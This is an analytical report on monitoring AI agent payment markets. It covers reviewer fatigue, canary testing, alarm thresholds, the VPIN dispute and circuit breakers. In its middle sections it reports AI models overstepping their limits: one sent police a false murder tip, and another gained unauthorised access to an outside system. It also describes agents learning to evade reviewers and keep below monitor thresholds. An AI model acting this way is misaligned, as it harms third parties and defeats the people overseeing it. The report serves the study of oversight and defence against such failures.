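Anthropic had a product to promote, and the testers were not protecting their own code, so the figure for people with something to lose may be higher than 13.6 percent. The stakes stayed the same throughout each session, so they don't explain the decline during sessions. Tiredness or habit might explain it, or the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

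The product was "auto mode", in which an AI classifier reviews the agent's actions in place of the user. It blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89 percent. The testers caught only six that it missed, so using both would have caught 89.6 percent. Auto mode became the default for many users in August. Those who switched must have approved a much smaller share of actions themselves, even though the share of dangerous actions blocked may well have risen. A monitor should therefore record whether a person, a fixed rule or another AI system approved each transaction, and test all three with planted errors.

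Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that the classifier did less well on 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, missing 17 percent of them. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. The classifier and the agent are both Claude models, so they may share blind spots. Anthropic hides the agent's explanations from the classifier so that they don't lead it to a bad decision. The company concedes that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for anyone who does check every action.

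### Testing the people who review payments

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) propose regularly testing overseers with planted errors, or "canaries". A payments firm could plant a duplicate invoice or a transfer to the wrong wallet, and have its software block the payment even if the reviewer approves it. Airports similarly add images of fictional weapons to X-rays of real bags.

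Such tests need many plants. If 1 percent of the 600 transactions that the team checks each hour are plants, the reviewers see six an hour. To detect a fall in the catch rate from 60 to 50 percent with reasonable confidence, the firm would need nearly 400 plants before the fall and as many after it, or about 64 hours of reviewing each time. Testing a single reviewer would take 20 times as long, which is most of a working year, so the tests are much better for measuring a team than for ranking its members.

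Mitchell and colleagues warn that testing reviewers with planted errors, or canaries, is workplace surveillance and that employers could use the data to judge performance. They would prefer that a reviewer who misses a canary get a break, a different task or retraining. They also warn that a measure can lose its value once people aim for it. Reviewers might learn to recognize canaries and catch those while missing real errors. Designers can only plant mistakes they have thought of, and an agent might learn which of its failures reviewers tend to overlook.

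Ordinary review records contain weaker clues, which are very easy to collect. Mitchell and colleagues suggest looking for reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, or that take no longer when the agent's work gets more complicated. Another bad sign is a reviewer who stops asking for more information when the stakes rise. Any of these could have an innocent cause. Experienced reviewers are often faster, for instance, and a firm could use plants to check whether they are still accurate.

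### Whether oversight wears out the overseer

Mitchell and colleagues think that "oversight degrades the overseer", a deeper problem than tiredness, which breaks might fix. A person who supervises an agent has to follow its plan, judge each step as an expert would and foresee side effects, while the agent produces text faster than anyone can read. People cope by taking shortcuts. Experienced developers, for example, assume that an agent will do what its plan says and that code is correct if it passes its tests. Supervisors also do less of the work themselves, so they lose the skills and knowledge of the situation needed to spot a subtle error. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this "irony of automation" in 1983. Operators get less practice as a system works better, and the rare failures that still need them are the hardest ones.

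The paper also describes a feedback loop. If developers train agents on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever sounds fluent and confident, training will favour agents that are easy to approve. The approval rate would then rise as oversight got worse.

One objection is that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user is expected to authorise. They also argue that agents are changing too quickly for people to catch up. The reply is reasonable, but it doesn't settle how large the effect is, because theirs is a position paper that draws its evidence from studies in areas such as essay writing, programming and older kinds of automation. Anthropic's experiment fits the claim about fatigue, but a single session is too short to show that anyone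 lost a skill.

A firm could measure skill loss by having reviewers do the underlying task without AI a few times a year and comparing their scores over several years. The paper recommends such exercises to preserve skills. That effect would complicate the measurement, because reviewers who took the test often might lose less skill than colleagues who never did.

### Errors that stay hidden

Even a good reviewer can only catch errors that reach them. On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic had set the model to invent and carry out example tasks on random web pages. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that its instructions ruled out purchases and creating accounts, among other things, but not submitting forms.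 The police found out on 7 October, when Anthropic told them, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The website had marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it, which prevented harm but also meant no detective saw the tip and questioned its source.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the real-world impact of this and similar cases as minimal. The police called the delay of more than two months in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". A monitor should record the time to detection separately from the time between detection and reporting, since better monitoring shortens the first but doesn't make a company tell the people affected any faster.

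Anthropic took about seven months to find another error. In January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 gained unauthorised access to another organisation's system during a security test that was mistakenly connected to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that an initial search of roughly 141,000 transcripts did not include those from the incident. Staff came across them in August while preparing files for an outside evaluator. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, had Claude review the 9.2 million that were flagged, and found no other cases as serious. Twenty human reviewers, each reading 30 transcripts an hour, would have needed about eight years of full-time work to read the flagged transcripts.

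Neither error involved a payment. A wrong payment might be noticed sooner, because it leaves a record and costs somebody money, but few people would complain about losing two cents.

The average discovery time can also rise when oversight improves. Suppose a firm's agents make ten errors in a month, and staff find six of them within a day and never find the other four. The average is one day or less. If the firm then searches harder and finds the other four after 200 days, the average jumps to about 80 days. A better measure would be the fraction of each month's errors that staff find within, say, 30 days. The firm never knows the total number of real errors, so it would have to estimate this fraction by planting errors in the records and checking how many staff find in that time.

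## Setting alarm thresholds, and how past warning signals performed

Someone has to decide which reading should set off an alarm, whether a monitor measures payments, feedback or human checks. Lowering this threshold catches more runaways but also produces more false alarms, which are alarms that no harmful event follows.

Suppose an indicator averages 100 in ordinary weeks and 130 in weeks when a runaway is starting. In both kinds of week, its readings follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10.

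| Threshold | Runaways caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 110 | 98% | About 8 a year |
| 120 | 84% | About 1 a year |
| 130 | 50% | About 1 in 14 years |

Changing the threshold to reduce false alarms increases missed transitions, and vice versa. Reducing both takes a better indicator or more data. *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions* (2012) recommends plotting this trade-off as a curve before relying on any warning signal. Even in the study's best-case scenario, reliable warnings were hard to get from simple statistics such as the variance.

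The best threshold depends on the cost of each error. Let p be the probability that an alarm is real, C the cost of responding to a false alarm, and L the net harm that responding to a real one prevents. On average, responding is worthwhile if pL is greater than (1 − p)C, which means

p > C / (C + L)

If a needless pause in trading costs $1 million and pausing a real runaway saves $50 million, a pause is worthwhile when the probability of a real runaway is above about 2 percent. If a needless pause costs $20 million, the probability has to be above about 29 percent. The company that chooses the threshold may not bear both costs. A payment company loses fees whenever it pauses its customers' agents, but much of the harm from a runaway could fall on other people, so the company would probably choose a higher threshold than the public would want.

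### Why most alarms would be false

When an event is rare, even an accurate alarm is usually wrong when it sounds. Suppose an alarm catches 90 percent of runaway episodes and sounds falsely in 1 percent of ordinary weeks, and a runaway starts in one week in 1,000. Over 100,000 weeks, the alarm would catch 90 of 100 runaways and sound falsely in 999 of the 99,900 ordinary weeks. Only 90 of its 1,089 alarms, about 8 percent, would be real.

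Catching more runaways would hardly change this. Even if the alarm caught all of them, only 9 percent of its warnings would be correct. For half its warnings to be correct at the original detection rate, it would have to sound falsely in no more than about one ordinary week in 1,100.

An alarm that is right 8 percent of the time can still be useful, because a runaway is about 80 times as likely as usual when the alarm sounds. In the example above, that would justify the $1 million pause but not the $20 million one. However, monitoring 50 markets with the same error rates would produce a false alarm about every two weeks, and staff might stop taking alarms seriously.

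Requiring two indicators to agree could greatly reduce false alarms. If both had these error rates and their errors were unrelated, 89 percent of joint alarms would be real, but the pair would catch only 81 percent of runaways. In practice, the errors would often be related. For example, a holiday sale could raise the number of payments, the agents' share and the estimated feedback together.

### VPIN and the flash crash

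The closest real test of a transaction-based alarm involved VPIN (volume-synchronized probability of informed trading). *The Microstructure of the ‘Flash Crash’* (Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara, 2010) reported that VPIN had captured a growing danger in the hours and days before the crash of 6 May 2010.

VPIN is meant to show when trading has become dangerous for market makers, the firms that stand ready to buy and sell. Market makers tend to lose money when they trade with better-informed people, and a surge of mostly buy or mostly sell orders suggests this is happening. Easley and colleagues call such order flow "toxic". If it becomes too toxic, market makers may leave the market, and then even a modest sale can lower the price a lot.

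The calculation has three steps.

1. Divide trading into buckets of equal volume, each about one-fiftieth of an average day's trading. For the E-mini, the futures contract at the centre of the crash, this is roughly 40,000 contracts.
2. Estimate how much of each bucket came from active buyers and how much from active sellers.
3. Take the difference between the two in each bucket, ignoring its direction, and average it over the last 50 buckets as a fraction of the bucket's size.

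As a formula, with V for the size of a bucket, n for the number of buckets, and V_B and V_S for the volumes bought and sold in each,

VPIN = Σ |V_S − V_B| / (nV)

If sellers started 28,000 of the 40,000 contracts in every bucket and buyers started 12,000, VPIN would be 0.4. Buckets fill faster in a busy market, so VPIN updates more often. On the day of the crash it updated 137 times, compared with an average of 50.

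The second step is the difficult one, because the data don't show directly whether the buyer or the seller started each trade. The first version of VPIN treated a whole minute's volume as buying if the price had risen and as selling if it had fallen. *Flow Toxicity and Liquidity in a High Frequency World* (Easley, Lopez de Prado and O'Hara, 2012) splits each minute's volume according to the size of the price change. Half the volume counts as buying if the price doesn't move, and 84 percent does if the price rises by one standard deviation.

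Easley and colleagues judge a VPIN reading by its rank among past readings. In their original account, VPIN was in its top 10 percent by 11:55 a.m. New York time and its top 5 percent by 1:08 p.m. At 2:30 p.m., two minutes before the large sale began, it reached the highest level in the E-mini's history. They suggested that exchanges could use VPIN to slow or halt trading before a crash, and that traders could buy a futures contract on it as insurance. They had also applied for a patent on VPIN and disclosed a financial interest in it.

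### The dispute over VPIN

Andersen and Bondarenko (2011), in *VPIN and the Flash Crash*, rebuilt VPIN from a complete record of E-mini trades. They confirmed that it rose through 6 May and reached its highest level in their data that day, but the peak came after the crash, too late for a warning. On 26 earlier days, or 4.3 percent of them, the first version of VPIN had been higher than it was just before the crash. The 2012 version had exceeded its own pre-crash level on 49 earlier days.

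They also found that heavy trading automatically raises the first version of VPIN. For example, if the direction of each minute's price change is random and a bucket takes 40 equally busy minutes to fill, the buying and selling minutes largely cancel out, and the average imbalance is 13 percent of the volume. If trading speeds up and the bucket fills in four minutes, less cancels out and the average rises to 38 percent, even though real buying and selling are no more one-sided than before.

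The 2012 version has a similar problem with volatility, the size of price movements. It infers the imbalance from price changes, so large price changes raise VPIN. More large changes often follow, so VPIN will seem to predict volatility even if it contains no information about who is buying and selling. Andersen and Bondarenko (2013), in *Reflecting on the VPIN Dispute*, argue that a fair test must control for current volume and volatility. When they controlled for both, VPIN added no predictive power.

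In their 2014 reply, *VPIN and the Flash Crash: A rejoinder*, Easley and colleagues wrote that the critics "attack a methodology we do not advocate" and that independent research had refuted their claims. They also maintained that VPIN had stayed above its 99 percent level for more than an hour before the crash. Andersen and Bondarenko calculated that during that hour the first version of VPIN had stayed above only its 95.3 percent level, and the 2012 version above only its 78.7 percent level.

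Much of the disagreement came from three choices.

| Choice | Easley and colleagues | Andersen and Bondarenko | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| How to group trades before classifying them | By the minute | Also by equal volume, and one trade at a time | With equal-volume groups, the first version's link with volatility turns negative |
| How to judge whether a reading is extreme | Its rank among all readings | The share of days with a reading that high | The 2012 version passes its 99 percent level on 3.1 percent of days, about eight times a year |
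| What to test | Whether high volatility follows high VPIN | Whether VPIN improves on forecasts from current volume and volatility | VPIN's predictive power disappears |

Easley and colleagues classified trades in bulk because, when they classified them one at a time, VPIN fell to unusually low levels after the crash, while the market was rising by more than 4 percent. They thought it highly unlikely that buying and selling had been so balanced and blamed misclassified trades. Andersen and Bondarenko replied that random errors in classifying single trades cancel out over many trades, while the bulk method's errors grow with volatility. They later built a more accurate classification from quotes and trades. *Assessing Measures of Order Flow Toxicity and Early Warning Signals* (Andersen and Bondarenko, 2015) found that VPIN predicted volatility only because volatility caused the bulk method's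 classification errors.

Wu, Song and Simon, researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, reported better results in *Sensitivity Analysis of the VPIN Metric*. They tested VPIN on 94 futures contracts over 66 months and counted an alarm as false if prices afterwards moved no more than in a random period of the same length. Choosing the settings that worked best on those data cut the false-positive rate from 20 to 2 percent, but the rate would probably be higher on new data. The test also can't settle the dispute, because it doesn't compare VPIN with a simpler forecast based on current volatility. Andersen and Bondarenko point out that López de Prado was also affiliated with the laboratory.

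Andersen and Bondarenko have the stronger case, because an alarm is only worth adding if it improves on existing measures. Their example is the VIX, an index of the volatility implied by option prices, divided by its average over the previous 21 days. At 2:00 p.m. on the day of the crash, this simple ratio was close to its 99 percent level, while the 2012 version of VPIN was at about its 80 percent level. The ratio isn't a proven alarm either, since one crash is far too little evidence.

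Indicators for agent markets need the same kind of test. For example, concentration or recirculation might rise whenever agents make more payments, in which case simply counting payments might give the same warning. VPIN's volume-based clock would also work poorly in markets where operators can cheaply fake payments, because the fake volume would speed up the clock.

### Critical slowing down

Another approach is to look for signs that a market is recovering more slowly from small disturbances. In theory, this "critical slowing down" happens near a tipping point, where a small further change would push a system into a very different state. A marble in a deep bowl rolls back quickly after a nudge. If the bowl gradually flattens, the marble takes longer to return, and eventually a small nudge sends it over the edge.

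A simple equation describes a system's distance x from its normal state:

dx = −αx dt + σ dW

Here α is the speed of recovery, σ is the size of the random shocks, and dW is the random part. The variance of x is σ²/(2α), and its autocorrelation, the correlation between its values a time τ apart, is e^(−ατ). Variance and autocorrelation both rise as α approaches zero near a tipping point. If α falls from 1 to 0.1 per day, the variance grows tenfold and the correlation between one day and the next rises from 0.37 to 0.90.

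An agent market should also recover more slowly from disturbances as its branching ratio approaches 1. If payments trigger others after an average of one minute, the effect of a burst of payments takes two minutes to fall to 37 percent of its initial size when the ratio is 0.5, and 20 minutes when it is 0.95. A gradual loss of human oversight might not involve a tipping point, so it might not produce this signal.

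Variance is a weaker warning sign than autocorrelation because larger shocks can also raise it. If shocks double in size while recovery stays equally fast, the variance quadruples but the autocorrelation doesn't change. Guttal, Raghavendra and colleagues (2016), in *Lack of Critical Slowing Down Suggests that Financial Meltdowns Are Not Critical*, found this pattern in three US and two European stock indices before major crashes, including those of 1929, 1987, 2000 and 2008 for the Dow Jones. Autocorrelation rose weakly or not at all, while variance rose strongly. They concluded that markets probably crash because shocks grow, not because they approach a tipping point.

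Rising variance had a mixed record as an alarm. In 115 years of Dow Jones data, the researchers found 16 periods when it rose very steadily. Nine preceded crises, including all four major crashes, and seven were false alarms. But by the dates in the study, one of the nine signals began more than three years before the 1929 crash and another more than four years before the dot-com crash. If an alarm has to come within a year of the crisis, only seven of the 16 succeed, so an investor or regulator would have had little idea when to act.

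*Endogenous Crashes as Phase Transitions* (Nayar and Islam, 2024), a smaller study, looked at S&P 500 shares between 2019 and 2024 and counted any fall of 20 percent as a crash. On average, autocorrelation again showed no trend before a crash, and volatility rose only weakly.

### Seven crypto cascades

Cryptocurrency markets, where much of the trading is automatic, offer a more recent test. Traders often use borrowed money to bet on a coin's price through contracts called perpetual futures. If a trader's losses get too large, the exchange's software closes the position. This forced sale pushes the price down further, which can trigger more of them. On 10 October 2025, such a cascade closed positions worth more than $19 billion in a few hours.

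Garcia Seuma (2026), in *Where does the criticality live?*, studied that event and six other bitcoin cascades since 2022. Each test requires choosing how to remove long-term trends from the data and how far back to look, so Garcia Seuma repeated it with 39 combinations of these settings. The table gives the number of combinations that showed a significant rise in autocorrelation before two of the cascades.

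| Data examined | August 2024 | October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Price | 28 of 39 | 4 of 39 |
| Total value of open positions | 3 of 39 | 23 of 39 |
| Ratio of active buying to active selling | 1 of 39 | 29 of 39 |

Before the October cascade, the warning appeared in traders' positions and orders but not in the price. In August, the pattern was almost the opposite. The price gave a signal before five of the seven events, and the other two followed sudden news about US tariffs. Garcia Seuma suggests that the five had built up over hours or days, which gave the price time to show slower recovery, but notes that seven events are too few to test this explanation.

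Rising variance appeared before nearly every cascade, but it also appeared in ordinary periods, so it was not a useful warning. The variance of the ratio of active buying to active selling was more consistent. It fell before all six cascades for which data existed, although the theory predicts a rise. Garcia Seuma ran the same test on 300 ordinary moments to check whether this was chance. The six cascades stood out clearly as a group, but two of them individually looked like ordinary moments. The measure is therefore informative about cascades in general but can't reliably warn of the next one.

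The study ran this check only on the buying-and-selling measure, so it doesn't show how often the price signal, which succeeded in five of seven cascades, would have raised a false alarm. All the data came from one exchange and didn't include minute-by-minute figures for forced sales.

### The bias in studying only collapses

Researchers often test a warning signal by looking back from a known collapse, which can make a useless signal look good. *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* (2012) demonstrates this with simulated systems that collapse purely by chance, without any decline in stability to warn of. Such a collapse usually takes a run of large shocks in one direction, and just beforehand those shocks can look like rising variance and autocorrelation. Researchers who keep only the simulations that collapsed will therefore find apparent warnings too often.

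The prosecutor's fallacy is to confuse the chance that a warning appears before a collapse with the chance that a collapse follows a warning. The first may be high while the second is low. To estimate the second, researchers also have to study systems that didn't collapse. *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series*, a review, recommends monitoring such systems as they develop and reporting negative results along with positive ones.

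Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues (2026), in *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings*, found signs of slower recovery in the temperatures of honeybee hives, as theory predicts. But these signs barely distinguished the colonies that later collapsed from those that survived. A fall in average temperature did slightly better, though still not very well. An indicator for agent markets would have to pass three tests that Proverbio and colleagues separate: the system can produce the signal in theory, the available data can reveal it, and the signal predicts a collapse.

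Jäger and Füllsack (2019) identify, in *Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis*, classes of systems that always show early warning signals but have no tipping point. Conversely, Boettiger, Ross and Hastings (2013) point out in *Early warning signals* that some systems change abruptly without slowing down first.

### Setting a threshold without a past runaway

Researchers can study past stock market crashes, but no agent economy has ever run away, so nobody can measure what fraction of runaways an alarm would catch. The frequency of runaways is almost as uncertain. Records of x402 payments go back to May 2025, or about 80 weeks. If every week had the same chance of starting a runaway, 80 weeks without one would rule out only chances above 3.7 percent a week, with 95 percent confidence.

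The chance could still fall anywhere in a wide range. The alarm in the earlier example would be right 78 percent of the time if the chance were 3.7 percent, but less than 0.1 percent of the time if it were one in 100,000. The record is also weak evidence about the future, because agents are becoming more capable.

False alarms are easier to measure because ordinary weeks are plentiful. Still, to show with 95 percent confidence that an alarm sounds falsely in fewer than 1 percent of weeks, a monitor would have to run for about 300 weeks without a false alarm. Shorter periods would supply more readings, but readings taken a minute apart are usually too similar to count as separate evidence. An alarm that leads someone to stop a real runaway before it does harm may also look like a false alarm afterwards.

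Researchers can simulate as many runaways as they want. *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions* suggests a suitable method. Researchers would simulate one market that is becoming unstable and one that is not, run each many times, and compare the indicator's readings. This would show the trade-off between missed events and false alarms at every alarm threshold, but only for the kinds of runaway they had programmed. It also wouldn't show how often runaways happen in real markets.

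Simulated runaways may not produce any warning. Guttal and colleagues ran a model in which traders copy each other's optimism or pessimism. Across the 5,000 runs they examined, neither variance nor autocorrelation rose consistently before abrupt price changes. We can't conclude from one model that real agent markets would behave this way, but the result is a reason to test an alarm on several very different simulations, preferably from teams that didn't design the alarm.

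An advantage of near misses is that they actually happened. Paddrik, Hayes and colleagues (2014), in a paper from the US Office of Financial Research, cite a count of 18,520 "mini flash crashes", or abrupt changes in the price of a single security, between 2006 and 2012. In an agent market, a near miss might be a loop of purchases that stopped only when the agents reached a spending limit. A shared database of such cases would show which indicators rose beforehand, and would be more useful if it also included ordinary periods for comparison.

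But small events may not resemble large ones. A loop that stops at a spending limit shows how a runaway might start, but not how it would spread to agents without limits. Operators would also have to report their near misses, and many would prefer not to publicise a fault that harmed nobody else.

Stress tests can show how an alarm performs under conditions that have not yet occurred. Bank supervisors ask what would happen to a bank in a severe recession, and a monitor's owner could similarly ask what would happen if a popular AI model failed or the largest facilitator stopped working. The owner could also plant small, harmless loops with a fixed budget in a real market, with the operators' consent, and count how many the alarm caught. This gives the most direct estimate of the detection rate but, like simulations, includes only faults that somebody has thought of. Tomašev and colleagues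 recommend continuous testing by people and by specialised AI systems, covering groups of agents as well as single ones.

The three substitutes can support a provisional threshold. The monitor's owner could start with the number of false alarms that staff can investigate properly, such as ten a year, and use ordinary data to find the threshold that produces about that many. Planted loops and simulations would then show roughly what the threshold misses. The owner should count separate alarms, not individual readings, to avoid the mistake that Andersen and Bondarenko found in the VPIN thresholds. With 50 readings a day, a threshold set at the top 1 percent of readings can produce an alarm every few weeks.

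### Hidden thresholds and the right to know the rules

A threshold that works at first may stop working once agents adapt to it. Tomašev and colleagues expect advanced agents to keep their activity just below any fixed limit. The same problem, known as Goodhart's law, arises when reviewers learn to spot planted errors. Agents could adapt without understanding the monitor. If developers keep versions that rarely trigger alarms and discard the others, the remaining agents will tend to be those that stay below the threshold, whether or not they are safe.

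*Distributional AGI Safety* predicts that agents will adapt to market alarms. It therefore recommends that monitors change their measures over time and keep the exact triggers secret. It also recommends withholding information about the monitoring systems and the market's internal design from all agents in the market. The prediction is plausible, but the paper doesn't cite a measured case of agents adapting to a market alarm.

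Keeping the rules secret makes it hard for honest operators to follow or contest them. If an alarm halts a company's business, the company needs to know what triggered it so that it can fix the fault or, if the monitor made a mistake, challenge the decision. Secret rules would also make it easier for officials to favour some companies or conceal a badly chosen threshold. Because of the risk of capture, Tomašev and colleagues call for ways to keep the overseers of agent markets accountable.

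Secrecy protects an alarm from agents that would adapt to it, but the VPIN dispute is a good argument for publishing at least the method, so that outsiders can find its flaws. Andersen and Bondarenko could find VPIN's problems because Easley and colleagues had described the calculation, and even then they needed help from journal editors to get some of the details. If a regulator had adopted VPIN as a secret trigger, outsiders might never have learned that it rose automatically with trading volume.

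As a compromise, the monitor could publish what it measures and the range its threshold falls in, but not the exact value. For example, it might choose a new threshold each week at random between 800 and 1,200 payments a minute. An operator whose agents stayed below 800 would never set off an alarm, while one whose agents reached 1,000 every week would set one off in about half of all weeks. Operators could still keep harmful activity below 800, so the monitor would need other indicators to detect it.

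Operators could also check afterwards that officials had followed the rules. Before each week, the monitor's owner could publish a hash of the threshold combined with a long random number, then reveal both values when the week ended. Anyone could then recompute the hash and confirm that nobody had changed the threshold during the week to target a particular company. If an operator appealed before the week ended, an independent reviewer could see the exact threshold in confidence.

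Changing the threshold would make it harder to judge how well the alarm has performed, since a drop from ten alarms one month to five the next might reflect only the new threshold. The monitor's owner should also record how often the indicator passes one fixed level, even if that level never triggers an alarm.

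## Acting on an alarm in time

If activity in an agent market doubled every 30 seconds and people needed ten minutes to respond to an alarm, activity would double 20 times before they acted, growing by a factor of about a million. A real market would stop growing sooner, because wallets would run empty, agents would reach their spending limits or the payment system would run out of capacity. But a runaway loop might hit those limits only after its agents had spent all the money they could access.

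The lead time between an alarm and the harm depends on how fast activity doubles. If the alarm sounds when activity reaches a level A, serious harm begins at a higher level H, and activity doubles every D minutes, then

lead time = D × log₂(H / A)

Suppose the alarm sounds at 10 times normal activity and harm begins at 1,000 times. If activity doubles every 30 seconds, it takes 6.6 doublings, or 3.3 minutes, to get from one to the other. Setting the alarm at five times normal activity would add only 30 seconds and cause more false alarms. A cascade this fast would leave time only for an automatic response.

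The same thresholds would leave almost a week to act if activity doubled daily, and about 13 years if it grew by 3 percent a month. At the slower rate, people could take their time deciding, but there would be no particular month in which they clearly had to decide.

The monitor's delay uses up some of the lead time. In an example from Nagaraj and Lee with illustrative numbers, a faulty trading agent would take 20 seconds to exceed its borrowing limit. The monitor checks the agent ten times a second, but the readings are noisy, so it needs about 35 checks, or 3.5 seconds, to detect the fault with confidence. The system then reacts within a twentieth of a second, well before the agent reaches the limit. If the monitor checked only every 30 seconds, 35 checks would take more than 17 minutes.

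### Graded responses

Most alarms for a rare event will be false, so the first automatic response should do little damage if it proves unnecessary. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev and colleagues propose circuit breakers with several levels. The mildest would raise transaction costs or limit the rate of requests for fast-moving agents or sub-markets. The most severe would pause all non-essential agent activity. Overseers would then analyse the anomaly, and the market could fully reopen once they had classified it and, if necessary, contained it. The paper doesn't list a complete halt in one sub-market, but this would be a natural step between the mildest and most severe levels.

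A mild measure can be enough if the branching ratio is only slightly above 1. Suppose each payment triggers an average of 1.05 others, and a new fee makes agents skip one purchase in ten. The ratio drops to about 0.95, so the cascade dies out. If the ratio started at 1.5, the same fee would lower it only to 1.35, and activity would keep growing.

A rate limit works however strong the feedback is. If 1,000 agents can each make at most 60 payments a minute, they can make at most 60,000 a minute in total. The limit would have to cover all of an operator's agents together, otherwise the operator could get around it by starting more.

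Tomašev and colleagues also suggest stronger measures against individual agents. Overseers could quarantine an agent, restrict its computing power or revoke its identity credentials. They could freeze its stake, a deposit it would have to make before high-stakes work and would lose if it acted maliciously or negligently. In an emergency, they could disable risky tools across the market, such as those that let agents modify themselves.

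Stopping an agent may not stop the work it has delegated. The paper therefore calls for reliable tracking of delegated tasks, and suggests that some automated overseers may need the authority to stop agents, since people would be too slow. A halt that misses a few sub-agents could soon be undone. If it stopped 99 percent of a loop's activity but the rest kept doubling every 30 seconds, activity would return to its old level in about 3.3 minutes.

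A successful rate limit also makes it harder to tell whether the underlying fault is gone, because completed payments fall either way. Nagaraj and Lee propose monitoring attempted payments as well as completed ones. If agents are still attempting 100,000 payments a minute while the limit allows 1,000, lifting the limit would restart the cascade.

### Who could act today

Each payment system gives different companies the power to intervene.

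| Response | Cards | Bank transfers | Stablecoins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow down one agent | The card issuer can decline payments above a limit | The payer's bank can limit or delay payments | A facilitator can refuse them or charge more, but the agent can switch to another |
| Revoke its credentials | The issuer or card network can cancel its token | The bank can withdraw its access to the account | Nobody can cancel a wallet's key |
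| Freeze its money | The issuer can block the card | The bank can freeze the account | The stablecoin's issuer may be able to block the address |
| Halt one sub-market | The network can stop serving a group of merchants | Each bank has to act separately | Sellers or facilitators have to agree |
| Pause agents generally | The network can decline all payments that carry agent tokens | Banks can't yet recognise most agent payments | Circle can pause all USDC transfers on a blockchain, including those people make |
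| Reverse a payment | Often possible through a dispute | Sometimes possible if the recipient's bank cooperates | The recipient has to send the money back |

Card companies have the most precise controls because the issuer approves each payment before it goes through. But these controls can't single out an agent that uses its owner's ordinary card number. Banks may have very little time to intervene, since an instant transfer in the euro area has to reach the recipient within ten seconds. Circle's power to pause USDC on a blockchain is the closest thing to an off switch for x402, but using it to stop a loop of two-cent payments would also stop every person and business that pays in USDC on that blockchain.

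Someone could also stop the agents instead of the money. According to Reid and colleagues, who can stop them depends on how the agents' owners govern them. An organisation that runs every agent in a system can stop them all. If several organisations share a platform under common rules, each can stop only its own agents and needs the others' cooperation to stop the rest. On open infrastructure, which includes most x402 trade, there is nobody to coordinate a shutdown.

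The companies with the power to act may also know too little to use that power well. Reed and colleagues cite an argument by Fraser and Suzor that accountability requires both knowledge and control. A card issuer can stop an agent's payments in a fraction of a second but may not know what they are for, while the agent's owner may know but be asleep at the time.

### 1,278 trading pauses in one day

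Stock markets provide the best evidence on how automatic halts perform. The five-second pause in E-mini futures trading during the 2010 flash crash is the usual example of success, but two later episodes were much less encouraging.

After that crash, US exchanges introduced price limits for individual securities, which took effect in stages from April 2013, according to the SEC. For each security, software sets a band around the average price of the previous five minutes and prevents trades outside it. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading pauses for five minutes.

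On 24 August 2015, US share prices fell sharply as soon as the market opened. Price limits triggered 1,278 trading pauses that day, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*. Of these, 1,058 were in 327 exchange-traded products, mostly funds whose shares trade on an exchange. Those products averaged more than three pauses each, while 80 percent of exchange-traded products had none.

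Gerig and Murphy, in *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*, found that the pauses occurred because trading surged while the traders who normally offer to buy and sell withdrew. Funds whose prices usually moved closely with the S&P 500 were more likely to pause. A fund's size and usual trading volume did not predict whether it would pause.

Other safeguards may have made things worse. InvestmentNews reports that nearly half of the securities held by these funds started trading late on the New York Stock Exchange because of rules meant to prevent sell-offs. Traders who normally keep a fund's price close to the value of its holdings therefore had trouble working out that value. Some funds traded far below it, the SEC's chair said in Markets Media's *August Volatility Draws SEC Scrutiny on ETFs*. But missing prices don't fully explain the problem, because a fund that tracks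 the Nasdaq 100 also swung wildly, even though all Nasdaq-listed shares had opened on time.

These figures don't show whether prices would have moved more or less without the pauses. InvestmentNews' *ETF scrutiny continues after chaos of Aug. 24* describes a survey in which fund providers, market makers and exchange officials agreed that the rules should change but did not agree on how.

Agent markets could have the same problem when one market depends on another. If a circuit breaker stopped all sales of port data, the consultancy's agent in the earlier example could still accept $40 orders for shipping forecasts but couldn't buy the data it needed to fulfil them. A circuit breaker that halts one sub-market should therefore at least notify the agents that buy from it.

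### China's four-day circuit breaker

China introduced a circuit breaker for its whole stock market at the start of 2016. Trading would stop for 15 minutes if the CSI 300, an index of large companies, rose or fell by more than 5 percent in a day, and for the rest of the day if it moved by more than 7 percent.

On the first trading day, Monday 4 January, the index fell 5 percent and trading stopped. When trading resumed, the index reached the 7 percent limit in seven minutes, on the highest volume of the day. Bloomberg's *China's seven-minute selling frenzy that shook global markets* (2016) describes investors rushing to sell before the second halt could trap them.

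On Thursday, the first halt came at 9:42 a.m., 12 minutes after China's stock market opened, according to Shine's *Circuit breaker may have exacerbated market’s plunge* (2016). After trading resumed, the index reached the 7 percent limit within about two minutes. The trading day lasted 29 minutes, including the 15-minute halt, as Cendrowski reported in *China’s Trading Day Only Lasted 29 Minutes* (2016). Actual trading lasted 14 minutes, according to the World Economic Forum's *What just happened to China’s stock markets?* (2016).

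The authorities suspended the circuit breaker that night. It had lasted four days, less than any other trading rule in the history of China's markets, according to Caixin's *New Stock Market 'Circuit Breakers' Last Just Four Days* (2016). BOFIT (2016), a research institute at the Bank of Finland, reported that the securities regulator said the rule had amplified volatility instead of calming the market. Share prices had fallen 12 percent in Shanghai and 15 percent in Shenzhen since the end of December.

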